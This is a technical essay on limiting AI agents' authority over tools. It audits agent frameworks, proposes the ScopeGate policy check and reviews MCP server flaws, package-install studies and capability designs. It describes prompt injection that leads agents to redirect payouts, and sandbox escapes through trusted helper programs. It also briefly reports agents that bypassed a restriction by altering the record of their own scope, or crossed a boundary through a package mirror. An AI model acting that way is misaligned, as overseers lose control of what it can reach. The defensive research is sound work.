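Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that passes messages between the model and its tools. In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit checked whether ordinary code in the framework compares the values in each tool call with a policy before the tool runs, and blocks the call if no rule permits it.

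Per-call authorization differs from tool exposure. Giving a support agent a refund tool lets it issue refunds, but doesn't determine how much it may refund or to whom. Checking the input's format doesn't help much either. A framework can reject an amount written in letters, but a thief's account number has the same format as a customer's.

All three frameworks limit tool exposure, and none does per-call authorization by default.

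| Framework | Default checks | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists, and its input usually has to have the right form | Rules about values, and any step in which a person approves calls |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Rules about values, and approval steps written into individual tools |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list, and the Stripe key permits it | Rules about the amount, the customer or the payment |

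LangChain lets developers attach code that runs when a tool is called, but this code is meant for observing calls and can't be relied on to block them. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns a message saying so to the model but raises no alert. The stakes are highest with the Stripe toolkit. Its key can limit an agent to certain kinds of operation, but within those limits the public code forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's own remote service, which may perform more checks.

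To show that the gap has consequences, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prewritten tool call that changed a shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code executed the call against a simulated shop, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. Because the call was prewritten, these tests show how the frameworks handle a bad call but don't measure how often a model would make one.

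Mellafe Zuvic does not classify any of this as a vulnerability. The frameworks' documented design makes the developer responsible for complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked. That design is defensible because a general-purpose library can't determine which refunds a particular shop owes. But a library could block any tool that moves money until the developer supplies a rule, much as npm 12 blocks install scripts until someone approves them. The Android study by Felt and colleagues suggests that many developers won't add checks unprompted.

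### ScopeGate, with a refund as the example

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and contains no language model itself. Suppose a shop's support agent reads a complaint and proposes refunding $40 to the customer's card. ScopeGate checks the proposal in this order:

1. The policy must list the refund tool. ScopeGate refuses any tool that the policy doesn't mention.
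2. Each restricted value must be on its list of permitted values. Here, the destination must be a card or account the shop has already verified.
3. The amount must be an ordinary number between zero and the policy's ceiling, say $100.
4. The application must supply a replay key, a label that identifies this particular refund. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and repeats the call, a payment service can recognize the key and pay only once.
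5. Anything that has not passed every check is refused by default, and so is any call that causes an error in ScopeGate.

In symbols, let the model propose tool $t$ with restricted values $a_k$ and amount $m$, and let $q$ be the replay key. ScopeGate allows the call only if

$$t \in T, \qquad a_k \in A_{t,k}\ \text{for every } k, \qquad 0 \le m \le M_t, \qquad q \text{ is present.}$$

The model chooses $t$, $a_k$ and $m$, while the operator sets the permitted tools $T$, the permitted values $A_{t,k}$ and the ceiling $M_t$. If injected text in the complaint leads the model to propose a stranger's account, $a_k$ changes but $A_{t,k}$ does not, so the call fails the second check.

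The protection disappears if a model can influence the policy. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation and that no part of it come from a model's output, even when the operator first writes it. The hotel experiments by Baig and colleagues support these requirements, because some of their agents bypassed a restriction by altering the record of their own scope.

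Writing the policy is the hard part. In the payout demonstration, the permitted set contained one account. A shop that issues refunds needs a different set for each customer, so someone has to write ordinary code that builds that set from the order records before the conversation starts. Even then, ScopeGate would allow a $40 refund to a genuine customer who is owed nothing. Its ceiling also limits each call but not the total.

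### How the tests went

A companion benchmark measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized call after reading injected text that presented the harmful action as necessary for the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the call at an average rate of 60.3%, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models.

The rates behind these averages vary widely. GPT-4o mini made the attempt every time and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but some flagships also had high rates, and Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups. The wording of the injected text made a large difference for some models. With Mistral Large, a crude demand succeeded at a rate of 0.027 and the task-related version at 0.459. With Latam-GPT in Spanish, the task-related version succeeded less often than the crude one (0.040 against 0.240), possibly because of how the model was set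 up for the test.

These rates all measure attempts, not breaches, in a sandbox with simulated payments and fake secrets. Results from models available by June 2026 may not predict how later models behave.

ScopeGate allowed none of the 48 attacks prepared by Mellafe Zuvic. In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 legitimate ones, and ScopeGate allowed none of the 29. ScopeGate also did not refuse any of 10 legitimate calls from two cheaper models.

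ScopeGate returns the same result for the same call every time, so repeating an attack adds little evidence, and the variety of attacks matters more. Preparing the 48 attacks revealed a bug in an early prototype, which accepted a "not a number" value as an amount because such a value is never greater than the ceiling. The test of legitimate calls is weaker. None of the ten calls was refused, but even if they were a random sample of a shop's calls, that result would be compatible with a true refusal rate of about 26%.

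One person wrote the policy check, the attacks and the benchmark, and the paired comparisons of wording used only single-turn conversations and one route for the injected text. Because of these limits, the claim that ScopeGate withstands determined attackers needs tests by people who didn't build it. The finding about the frameworks is unaffected, since anyone can check it by reading the pinned code. ScopeGate also controls only the calls that pass through it, not what the model tells a user.

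### Coding tools and the programs around them

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), written for the company Pillar Security, reports that trusted programs outside the sandbox acted on what agents had written. This happened in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. These cases do not meet the formal condition for a confused deputy, but the restriction on the agent still fails, as in the example of the restricted agent on a developer's laptop.

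Pillar lists five of its seven findings as fixed, and OpenAI paid a reward for one of them. Google accepted both reports about Antigravity as valid security vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. For one, it said an attacker would need to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a project containing injected text. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported in July 2026 that Google had not patched either vulnerability.

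Most of the controls that Cohen and colleagues recommend would work however the attack began:

- Sandboxes should deny everything they don't explicitly permit.
- Helpers should run under the same limits as the agent's own commands where possible, and agents should reach privileged background services only when a task needs them.
- A person should approve any change an agent makes to files that control automation on the computer.
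- Rules about commands should cover the whole command and its effects, as ScopeGate's rules cover the values in a call.
- The system should record whether a user, a downloaded project or an agent created each file.

Google's reason concerns how an attack would start, which is a sensible basis for deciding what to repair first but a poor reason to leave the boundary as it is. Developers routinely open projects that strangers wrote, as Pillar also replied, according to The Next Web. The instruction file that Forever Security disclosed in October 2026 shows that people write text meant to misdirect coding agents, though it doesn't show how often such text works. An agent may also cross a boundary while pursuing its task without being deceived, as OpenAI's agents did through the company's package mirror.

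The controls have drawbacks, and whether they are worth accepting should depend partly on how difficult an attack is. Coding agents have good reasons to edit build settings, so an approval prompt for each change would interrupt ordinary work, and people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them. Some helpers also can't do their job without more access than the agent has. Pillar sells a product that monitors files passed between agents and other programs, so it has a commercial interest in the problem seeming urgent.

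### Document converters that fetch any address

Microsoft's MarkItDown is a real document converter offered through MCP, like the one in the opening example. It turns documents into Markdown, a simple text format that models read easily. PyPI's *MarkItDown-MCP* page describes a server with one tool, which accepts any web address or local file address. The server doesn't identify its callers, and it runs with the privileges of whoever started it.

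Two security companies warned Microsoft that its MarkItDown MCP server was dangerous. One of them, OX Security, reports in *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* that it told Microsoft in December 2025 that any program on the same computer could use a running server to read the user's files. Microsoft replied that the server was "working as designed" because it never has more privileges than the user who starts it and by default accepts connections only from the same computer.

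In January 2026 BlueRock reported that the server would also fetch internal network addresses, which could reveal the cloud credentials of some cloud machines. According to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*, Microsoft saw no significant risk to customers, because a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way it wasn't designed for.

Microsoft's first reply compares the server with its user, whereas a confused deputy is a matter of comparing the server with its *requester*. The answer then varies:

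| Requester | Access gained through the server |
|---|---|
| An unrestricted program run by the same user | None |
| Another person's program on the same computer | The first user's files |
| A sandboxed agent that can call the server | Files and network addresses outside the sandbox |
| A stranger, if someone has opened the server to the internet | The machine's files and its position on the internal network |

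Microsoft is right about the first row, which describes many ordinary installations, but wrong about the third. Its second reply doesn't correct this, because an agent can choose the address without the user deliberately doing anything. GCVE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025), a public vulnerability record for another converter offered through MCP, describes an attack of this kind, in which a crafted prompt leads the agent to request an address and read the response.

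Microsoft later made its instructions more explicit. A copy on Glama's *markitdown-mcp* page says the server is for "local trusted agents" and warns that the tool can read any file its user can read, and any data from the network. It advises people who need more security to run the server in a container or virtual machine. The advice is sound, but requiring a "trusted" agent is awkward because people use the converter to give agents documents that strangers wrote.

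The PyPI page already recommended running the server in a container for one common setup. The container limits the server to folders the user chooses to share, which removes most of the risk to files. The same instructions leave the server connected to the network, so the container alone does not stop it from fetching internal addresses.

Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* sets out the usual fixes for network requests. A server should check a request's final destination, allow only listed destinations, and run where it has no route to internal services. Isolating the server in this way still works if the address check is flawed, as it was in the other converter. That check was meant to block private addresses, but MITRE's *CVE-2025-65512* (2025) records that callers could get around it.

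An allowlist of destinations suits a tool that connects to one company's service better than a converter that people want to use on any web page. A converter could leave fetching to the agent, which would retrieve the document under its own limits and send the contents with the request. MarkItDown already accepts data URIs, which contain the data itself, and a version that accepted only these could convert most documents without access to files or the network. This is similar to Hardy's repaired compiler, which received the output file itself instead of a name to look up.

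Other maintainers have treated similar behaviour as a flaw. Docling, a converter library that is not an MCP server, had an option that let an untrusted web page make network requests while Docling rendered it. The option was off by default, but OSV's *Docling* (2026) lists it as a vulnerability that the maintainers fixed in version 2.91.0. Docling's requests came from inside the document, as with ImageMagick, whereas MarkItDown's come from whoever calls it. Anthropic's MCP server for Git is a closer comparison. According to Petri, the company Cyata found that callers could use it to reach files outside the approved folders, and in December 2025 Anthropic removed one tool and tightened the server's checks.

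### Counting the servers

BlueRock also scanned servers other than MarkItDown on the public internet. Security Horror's *Old Bug, New Delivery* (2026) and CloudSEK both report that 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers were open to server-side request forgery, one of the classes of flaw in OpenAI's package mirror. That is about 2,500 servers, which matches Bishop Fox's account. The figure leaves out servers on laptops and internal networks, where MarkItDown is meant to run, and it counts exposed servers whether or not anyone had broken into them.

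How far to trust such a percentage depends on how often the scanner is wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured this for a scan of the public MCP registry. The registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and Kraishan could obtain and scan code for 14,353 of them. The scanner searched for suspicious patterns in the code without running anything. Kraishan then checked 42 findings of each of seven types by hand and multiplied each raw share by the fraction that held up:

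$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{\text{servers flagged}}{\text{servers scanned}} \times \frac{\text{findings confirmed}}{\text{findings checked}}$$

The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers as reachable over a network without authentication. Of the 42 findings checked, 30 were correct, so the corrected share is about 6.8%. For servers that fetch addresses without checking them, 30 of 42 findings were also correct, so an uncorrected count from this scanner would be about 40% too high. BlueRock's method may be more or less accurate than this scanner. For ambient authority, only 10 of 42 findings were correct, because a pattern in the code rarely shows whether a program ever uses its broad access.

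*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers instead. In July 2026 Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet, tested 414 of them and found 68 reportable flaws of all kinds, including request forgery. Even if each flaw was on a different server, 16% of the tested servers would be affected, well below BlueRock's share for request forgery alone.

The two results can both be right. A live test finds only the flaws it triggers from outside, and its results reflect protections, such as firewalls, that don't appear in the code. The results also depend on timing, since 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* found an even larger gap between suspected and confirmed flaws. Only 4.1% of the flaws that AI tools identified in MCP server code were exploitable, and the company estimates that 3.1% to 8.6% of more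 than 19,000 code repositories contain an exploitable flaw.

All of these studies count each server once, however many agents use it. The registry scan covers code that people can install on their own computers, but it doesn't show whether anyone has, and it excludes servers that companies write for their own use. Estimating how many agents can reach an unsafe converter would require installation figures and details of how each agent's sandbox treats local servers.

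## Experiments on what agents check before they install software

Many of the audited frameworks and servers leave safety checks to their callers, and package installers mostly do the same. A helper that accepts an agent's choice of package without checking it adds no protection beyond the agent's own checks.

### A pre-registered audit

Software projects can publish evidence of where their releases come from. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether agents look at four kinds of evidence, or trust signals:

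- a *signed release*, which anyone with the project's public key can check
- a *build attestation*, a signed build record like npm's provenance
- a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components inside
- a *channel declaration*, a file stating which accounts and websites speak for the project

Shan selected six research projects from a list of 87, using a random order and fixed screening rules. Three were from supercomputing and three from quantum computing. Each project had nine versions. In each trial, an agent received one version in an isolated container, along with a request to install it. Shan then checked the container's logs, rather than the agent's own account, to see whether the agent had opened a trust signal before deciding whether to install.

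| Version of the project | Trials | Opened a signal first |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 384 | 0 |
| Bill of materials added | 192 | 1 |
| Valid signed release added | 192 | 0 |
| Signed release from the wrong signer | 192 | 1 |
| Valid attestation added | 192 | 4 |
| Attestation from the wrong signer | 192 | 0 |
| Channel declaration added | 192 | 2 |
| All four signals, all valid | 192 | 0 |
| Project's own descriptive files contradict one another | 192 | 1 |

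Agents opened a signal in 9 of 1,920 trials (0.5%), and opening a file doesn't verify it. No agent ran a command to verify a signature or attestation, so none reached the step that would reveal a wrong signer.

All nine cases came from Claude Sonnet 5, in 360 trials. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had none in 360, and a small open-weight model running on Shan's own computer had none in 1,200. The small model usually finished in two turns without exploring the project. It also accounts for most of the trials, and without it the overall rate rises to 1.25%, which is still very low.

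A further 194 trials tested three stronger models on the unmodified version and the version with all four signals. Kimi K2.6 opened a signal once in 72 trials, and GPT-5.6 never did in 72. Claude Fable 5, which cost about a dollar per trial, opened none in 50, but with so few trials that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.1%.

Shan pre-registered the hypothesis, scoring rules and stopping rules on 22 August 2026, eight days before the first trial. Pre-registration keeps a researcher from choosing the rules after seeing which ones give a more striking result. Sonnet 5 opened a signal in four further trials, but the registered rules excluded these because it did so only after running the installation, when the signal could no longer change its decision. Shan also followed the rules in stopping Fable 5's trials at 50 of a planned 72, when spending reached the $100 cap. Shan reports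 one departure from the plan, replacing the small model because the original choice produced no usable output in pilot trials.

Although the audit was pre-registered, its test was not very realistic. The signature covered a separate archive of the source code, while the agent installed the copy it had been given, which also contained the key for checking the signature. Even from a successful check, a careful agent would have learned little about the files it was about to install. The container was also offline and had few tools, so the agents may not have had a program for checking signatures, though the logs would have recorded an attempt. The audit is good evidence that agents don't look for proof of origin unprompted, but weaker evidence that they would ignore it when it mattered. pnpm's rule about weaker release evidence doesn't depend on agents checking, because the package manager makes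 the comparison itself.

### Misleading setup instructions

Two months earlier, Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, tested how agents react to signs of danger. Shan cites their study as the nearest earlier measurement. Bagmar and Saraf asked agents to set up Python projects they had prepared, whose setup instructions or other files led to an unsafe package, and didn't mention security. They tested nine combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it, using Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, Codex and Cursor.

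An agent counted as catching a problem only if it avoided or flagged it before installing. The table totals the results across all nine combinations for the main types of problem.

| Problem | Caught before installation |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name in the instructions | 268 of 270 |
| Misspelling in the project's list of dependencies | 270 of 270 |
| Plausible alternative spelling of a real name | 217 of 270 |
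| Untrusted package server on the same computer | 17 of 90 |
| Untrusted package server on the internet | 30 of 90 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
| Error message recommending an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |

Agents were good at noticing wrong package names but poor at questioning where a package came from. Bagmar and Saraf suggest this is because models have read many security warnings about misspelled packages, while legitimate company projects often use extra package servers. They concede that an agent can reasonably take a server on the same computer for a developer's own test copy, so failing to question it is more excusable than failing to question the one on the internet.

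Ignorance does not explain the zero for vulnerable versions, since Claude Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code, but only after installing the package. A late warning has some value for a vulnerable library, which does no harm until somebody exploits it, but it comes too late for a malicious package, because the install script has already run. In 68 of the 91 runs in which agents tried to install a wrongly named package, they also warned about it only after the attempt.

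The package manager's output also affected whether agents reported vulnerabilities. npm prints known vulnerabilities after an installation, while the standard Python and Rust tools do not. In a separate test with 20 vulnerable packages for each language, Opus 4.8 relayed npm's warning every time and GPT-5.5 did so once. Neither model mentioned any vulnerabilities when the tool printed no warning.

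### Better models or better surrounding software

Bagmar and Saraf then ran the same model on the same project in different agent software. Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted server on the same computer in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Copilot CLI did better when the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the server was on the internet. Sonnet caught that server in all 10 runs in Copilot CLI and none of 10 in Claude Code.

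They attribute Claude Code's advantage to a pause for approval before each command, and Copilot CLI's to security advice in its standing instructions. The experiment doesn't establish either explanation, because the products differ in many other ways. Every session also ran without a person present, so nobody could have used the pause. Shan compared two versions of agent software that differed only in whether they asked for approval. Agents opened a signal in 3 of 960 trials with approval and 6 of 960 without. These rates are too low to rule out an effect, but they don't support the idea that an approval step makes an agent more careful.

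Results also depended on the model. Within Claude Code, Opus 4.8 caught every problem with a package's source, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 missed both untrusted servers in every run. Mellafe Zuvic's benchmark of 27 models also found wide differences. But more expensive models weren't always more careful. Haiku caught 23 of 30 plausible alternative spellings, while the more expensive Sonnet 4.6 caught 19, and every model installed the vulnerable versions.

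Instructions helped agents detect only the problem they named. When Bagmar and Saraf gave three Codex models increasingly specific advice about package sources, the models went from detecting 0% to 93% of untrusted sources that didn't appear in the install command. The same advice had no effect on how often they detected vulnerable versions. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to check versions raised its detection of one vulnerable package from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10.

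Ordinary code can check all of these things every time. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program that inspects each Python install command before it runs, checking the package's name, age, source and known vulnerabilities. It caught 10 of the 11 scenarios they tested, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had missed. Its name and source checks wrongly stopped 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. Because they had built the program for these scenarios, the result shows that such a check is feasible but doesn't show how well it would work against new attacks.

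The only scenario it missed was the error message, which every agent caught. The recommended package was real and the install command looked normal, so only the agent could see that the suggestion came from an unusual source. A privileged installation service has the same limitation, because it receives a package name without the text that led the agent to choose it.

In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) tested a similar check for outdated packages. They gave agents 60 programming tasks that didn't mention any package, and ran each task three times. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, chose an outdated version in 42 of the 146 runs in which it used the expected package (29%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in OpenCode, another coding tool, did so in 54 of 139 (39%). The check, also called YUL, looks up the latest release whenever an agent declares a package, blocks older versions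 and tells the agent which version to use. With YUL on, Opus again started with an outdated version in 42 runs, and ended with the latest in 39 of them. DeepSeek ended with the latest in 52 of 54 such runs.

Much of the difference between tasks came from the helpers. Neither model chose an outdated version in any of the 61 npm and Python runs without YUL, mostly because the agents used package-manager commands that select the latest release by default. GitHub's automated workflows have no such command, and the models chose outdated versions in all 60 of those runs. A helper with a good default may therefore prevent more outdated installs than a warning to the model.

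Agent software also affects whether a model accepts a correction. OpenCode presented YUL's message to DeepSeek as an unexplained tool error. DeepSeek sometimes treated the message as a possible prompt injection, and in two runs it never accepted the right version. Claude Code identifies such messages as coming from a check the user installed, and Opus followed them without flagging them as suspicious.

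YUL's rule has a drawback that these tests could not reveal. The newest release usually has the most security fixes, but it is also where malicious code first appears when a package is hijacked. During the axios attack, a check that required the latest version could have led agents to install the malicious release, while pnpm's one-day wait would have kept them from installing it.

These results favour having software check whatever it can look up, such as a package's source, version and age. Better models are more useful for judging whether a suggestion makes sense in context. An organization's existing installation service is a good place for the software checks, since they would apply to every agent that calls it, regardless of model or product.

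### Packages whose names nobody owned

A field study reported in August 2026 suggests that agents make similar mistakes outside the laboratory. Many companies now publish documentation for AI agents in a file called llms.txt. In *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, Heaton (2026) reports that the researcher Alon Hertz scanned 6,214 websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 of them, the files named packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

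Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when installed. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and dozens followed. The packages also recorded which program had started each installation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* names the agents involved. Hermes is made by Nous Research.

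Two accounts of the study agree on its central finding but differ in some details. Heaton gives 8,265 documentation files in total and 227 install commands. The Japanese news report *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026) gives 8,565 files, more than 237 references to unregistered names, and a first installation within four minutes.

Spotting misspellings would not have helped these agents, because they installed exactly what a company's official documentation told them to. A check that the package exists, such as YUL's, would have stopped them only until someone registered the name. Bagmar and Saraf's program also blocks packages first published less than 30 days earlier, so it would have blocked Hertz's package at first, but an attacker could get past this check by waiting a month.

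The published accounts don't include the number of agents that read the same instructions and declined to follow them, so the study provides no failure rate. Most documentation of this kind may also have few readers, since Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 97% of llms.txt files never get read.

Models can also produce unowned package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested that year's leading models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The model with the lowest rate gave 605 different nonexistent names over 39,969 prompts. These names appeared in the models' answers. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package usually gets an error, so the danger begins when somebody registers a name that models tend to repeat.

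### Whether human approval is a fair baseline

Neither laboratory study tested whether a person would have made the checks that the agents missed. Bagmar and Saraf had no human comparison group. In Shan's trials, a script granted all 4,498 requests for approval, so Shan measured only the effect of asking, without a person who might refuse.

People also install the wrong packages. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2016 thesis by Tschacher, who published packages under misspelled names and counted 45,334 installations in two weeks. More recently, the security company Aikido registered 128 unclaimed names for npx, a command that downloads and runs an npm package in one step. Its *npx confusion unclaimed package names* reports 121,539 downloads in seven months. Scanners and mirrors account for 60 to 100 downloads per release, or at most about 12,800 in total if each package had only one release. The rest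 could have come from people, agents or automated builds, and the download count doesn't show how many came from each.

The best direct comparison of agents and people comes from proposed changes to real projects. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 117,062 changes to dependencies and found that agents selected versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of cases, while people did so in 1.64%. The agents' mistakes were also harder to repair, since 36.8% of them required a major upgrade, compared with 12.9% of the people's. Agents introduced 924 vulnerabilities and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and fixed 1,975. Agents did worse, but they may have been working on different tasks, and a developer who sets out to update old packages will fix more vulnerabilities.

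An approval step should therefore be tested like any other defence. It could work well if the person approving the install sees the package's source, age and known vulnerabilities. A person who sees only the install command would often have no more information than the agents did, and in some of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios the command alone would not have revealed the problem.

### From staged tests to daily use

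An experiment that plants an unsafe package measures how often agents install it once they encounter it, but the danger in daily work also depends on how often they encounter one. Bagmar and Saraf estimated this roughly by searching public code on GitHub. They found about 155,000 repositories that specified a vulnerable version of one of 20 Python packages, but only one to a few thousand repositories per language that used a package server they considered untrusted. By this measure, vulnerable versions, which no agent caught, are far more common than untrusted servers, though a vulnerable version is usually less harmful than a malicious package.

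Installation was also the whole task in both laboratory studies. Bagmar and Saraf gave each agent a single request, and Shan stopped each trial after 30 turns. In real use, an agent more often installs something partway through a long job, perhaps to get past an error. It might examine the package less closely, or it might have enough context from the project to notice that something is out of place. Short sessions can't show which effect is larger. They also show little about what happens after an installation, especially in Shan's trials, where about two-thirds of the install commands failed, mostly because the container had no access to other packages.

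False alarms are just as hard to judge from staged projects. Bagmar and Saraf's agents raised none on a few harmless projects, but companies have good reasons to use private package servers, unusual package names and old versions, which agents could mistake for threats. An installation service could measure both kinds of error in ordinary work if it recorded every package that agents requested, including those it refused.

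## Ways to pass limited authority between an agent and its helpers

Developers can use a log of agents' requests to find mistakes afterwards. To prevent mistakes, they can change what a request includes so that a helper gets only the authority the task needs. A useful test case is an agent that may open files in only one project folder and asks the converter from the opening example to turn a scanned contract, contract.pdf, into a text file, contract.txt.

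In the usual design, the agent sends two file names and the converter opens both files with the developer's full access. If injected text leads the agent to name a file outside the project, the converter reads that file too. The converter could compare each name with a list of the agent's folders, but it would need to identify the calling agent and have a current copy of the list. A name can also start to refer to a different file after the converter checks it.

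### Passing an open file

When a program on a Unix system such as Linux or macOS opens a file, the operating system checks the program's permissions and gives it a *file descriptor*, a number that stands for the open file. The program can then send the descriptor through a Unix domain socket, a channel between processes on one machine, and the recipient can use the file without opening it. A process can't gain access to a file by guessing a number. UT Austin's slides describe a fix for Hardy's compiler that uses this method, in which a small launcher opens the debugging file and passes its descriptor to the compiler.

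In the redesigned task, the agent software opens contract.pdf for reading and contract.txt for writing, under the agent's limits, and sends the converter the two file descriptors. If the agent tries to open a file outside the project, the operating system refuses, so the agent has no descriptor to send. The converter no longer needs to identify the caller or check which files it may open.

But the converter still has the developer's full access for everything else it does. A reference inside the contract could make it copy another file into the output, as in the ImageTragick flaws. A bug in its image-handling code could expose everything the developer can reach.

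Ordinary descriptors also grant more authority than they appear to. Watson, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Capsicum* that even a read-only descriptor permits some changes to a file's settings, such as who may access it. A descriptor is also hard to revoke, because it keeps working after the owner tightens the file's permissions, until the converter closes it or exits.

MCP messages are text and can't carry a file descriptor. A converter offered through MCP would need a second channel to receive one. Alternatively, the agent could send the contract's contents, which works well for a short document but less well for a large video.

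### Removing the converter's other authority

Capsicum is a set of additions to the Unix-like operating system FreeBSD that removes a process's ambient authority. A process can enter *capability mode*, after which it can't open files by their full names, contact network addresses or refer to other processes by number. It can't leave this mode, and every process it starts inherits the same limits. Capsicum can also limit a descriptor to a list of permitted operations, chosen from about 60. When a process copies a limited descriptor, it can remove operations from the list but can't add any, so the operating system enforces attenuation.

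The converter now loads its libraries and fonts, receives a read-only descriptor for contract.pdf and a write-only descriptor for contract.txt, and enters capability mode before reading the contract. Any attempt to open another file then fails. Hostile content that takes control of the converter can use only those two files and whatever else the converter had already opened.

Watson and colleagues made nearly the same change to gzip, a compression tool. One part of the program opens the input and output files and passes their descriptors to a sandboxed process, which does the compression. The change added 409 lines, about 16% of the program, and a fixed delay of 2.4 milliseconds. At first the new version seemed to run faster than the original, because the programmers had forgotten to send the user's chosen compression level to the sandboxed process, which therefore used the wrong algorithm.

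Programs also tend to need more access than their developers expect. Researchers put tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic, into capability mode by adding two lines of code. It then failed to look up the names of computers, because a library tried to open a settings file only after the switch. It also still had a descriptor that let it read the user's key presses, so the researchers restricted that descriptor in a further change. A document converter might similarly fail on a contract with an unusual font. Still, the work can be modest when a program is already split into parts. Chromium, the browser behind Google Chrome, needed about 100 lines of code for Capsicum, compared with 22,350 for its Windows sandbox.

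The sandboxed converter can still leave out a clause, or copy an instruction hidden in the scan into contract.txt, where the agent will read it. File permissions can't prevent either problem. Capsicum also doesn't control which input the agent chooses, so a misled agent can still submit any file it can open itself.

### Letting the user choose the file

Traditional Unix permissions protect users from one another. As *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (2017) explains, today's personal devices must also protect each user from that user's own applications.

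A *powerbox* grants limited authority through an ordinary file picker. The picker belongs to a trusted part of the desktop that can reach all the user's files, while the application starts with access to none of them. When the application needs a document, the picker appears, the user selects a file, and the application receives access to that file alone. Selecting the file grants the permission, so the user doesn't have to answer a separate prompt. Flatpak, a system for distributing sandboxed Linux applications, offers pickers of this kind through services called *portals*.

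For the conversion, the agent requests a document, the developer picks contract.pdf and a place for the output, and the picker passes both open files to the converter. The agent no longer needs access to the folder. If injected text tells it to convert a file of passwords, it can only open a picker, and the developer would still have to select that file. The agent might persuade the developer with a plausible explanation, so the picker should show which program made the request and keep that program's text clearly separate from the picker's own.

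The user has to make the selection. Watson and colleagues discuss Plash, a related idea for the command line. The shell opens the files that a user names and runs each program in a sandbox with only those files. This could work with almost no changes to the programs. But if an agent types the command, the agent chooses the files and the shell opens them with the user's full access, which makes the shell the confused deputy. An agent that can control the mouse could defeat a graphical picker in the same way.

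Picking files one at a time is also impractical for a job with 400 contracts, or one that runs overnight. The developer could select the whole folder at the start, but that would give the converter more access than any single conversion needs. Choosing a file takes more thought than clicking "Allow", but people who do it often can still get careless. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* advises against remembering an approval that makes an exception to a sandbox's rules, since a later malicious request could reuse it.

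### Tokens that a holder can narrow

Descriptors work only within one machine. Suppose the contract is in cloud storage and the converter runs on another company's server. Cloud services commonly use *bearer tokens*, secret strings that give access to anyone who presents them. If the agent sent its own token to the converter, the converter could reach everything in storage that the agent can.

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes bearer tokens that a holder can restrict without contacting the service that issued them. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code, or produce the right code for a new message without the key.

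The storage service keeps a root key $K$ and gives each macaroon an identifier $n$. The first signature is

$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, n),$$

and each further restriction $c_i$ produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

$$s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

A macaroon contains the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the *latest* signature.

Suppose it is 14:00 and the agent software holds an unrestricted macaroon for the project's storage, with signature $s_0$. It adds three restrictions before it contacts the converter:

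| Restriction added | New signature |
|---|---|
| $c_1$: file = contract.pdf | $s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, c_1)$ |
| $c_2$: action = read | $s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, c_2)$ |
| $c_3$: time before 14:05 | $s_3 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_2, c_3)$ |

The converter receives $n$, the three restrictions and $s_3$, and presents them to the storage service when it asks for the contract. The service recalculates the chain from $K$ and compares the result with $s_3$. It then checks that the request is to read contract.pdf and that the time is before 14:05. The converter returns the text in its reply, so it needs no permission to write to storage.

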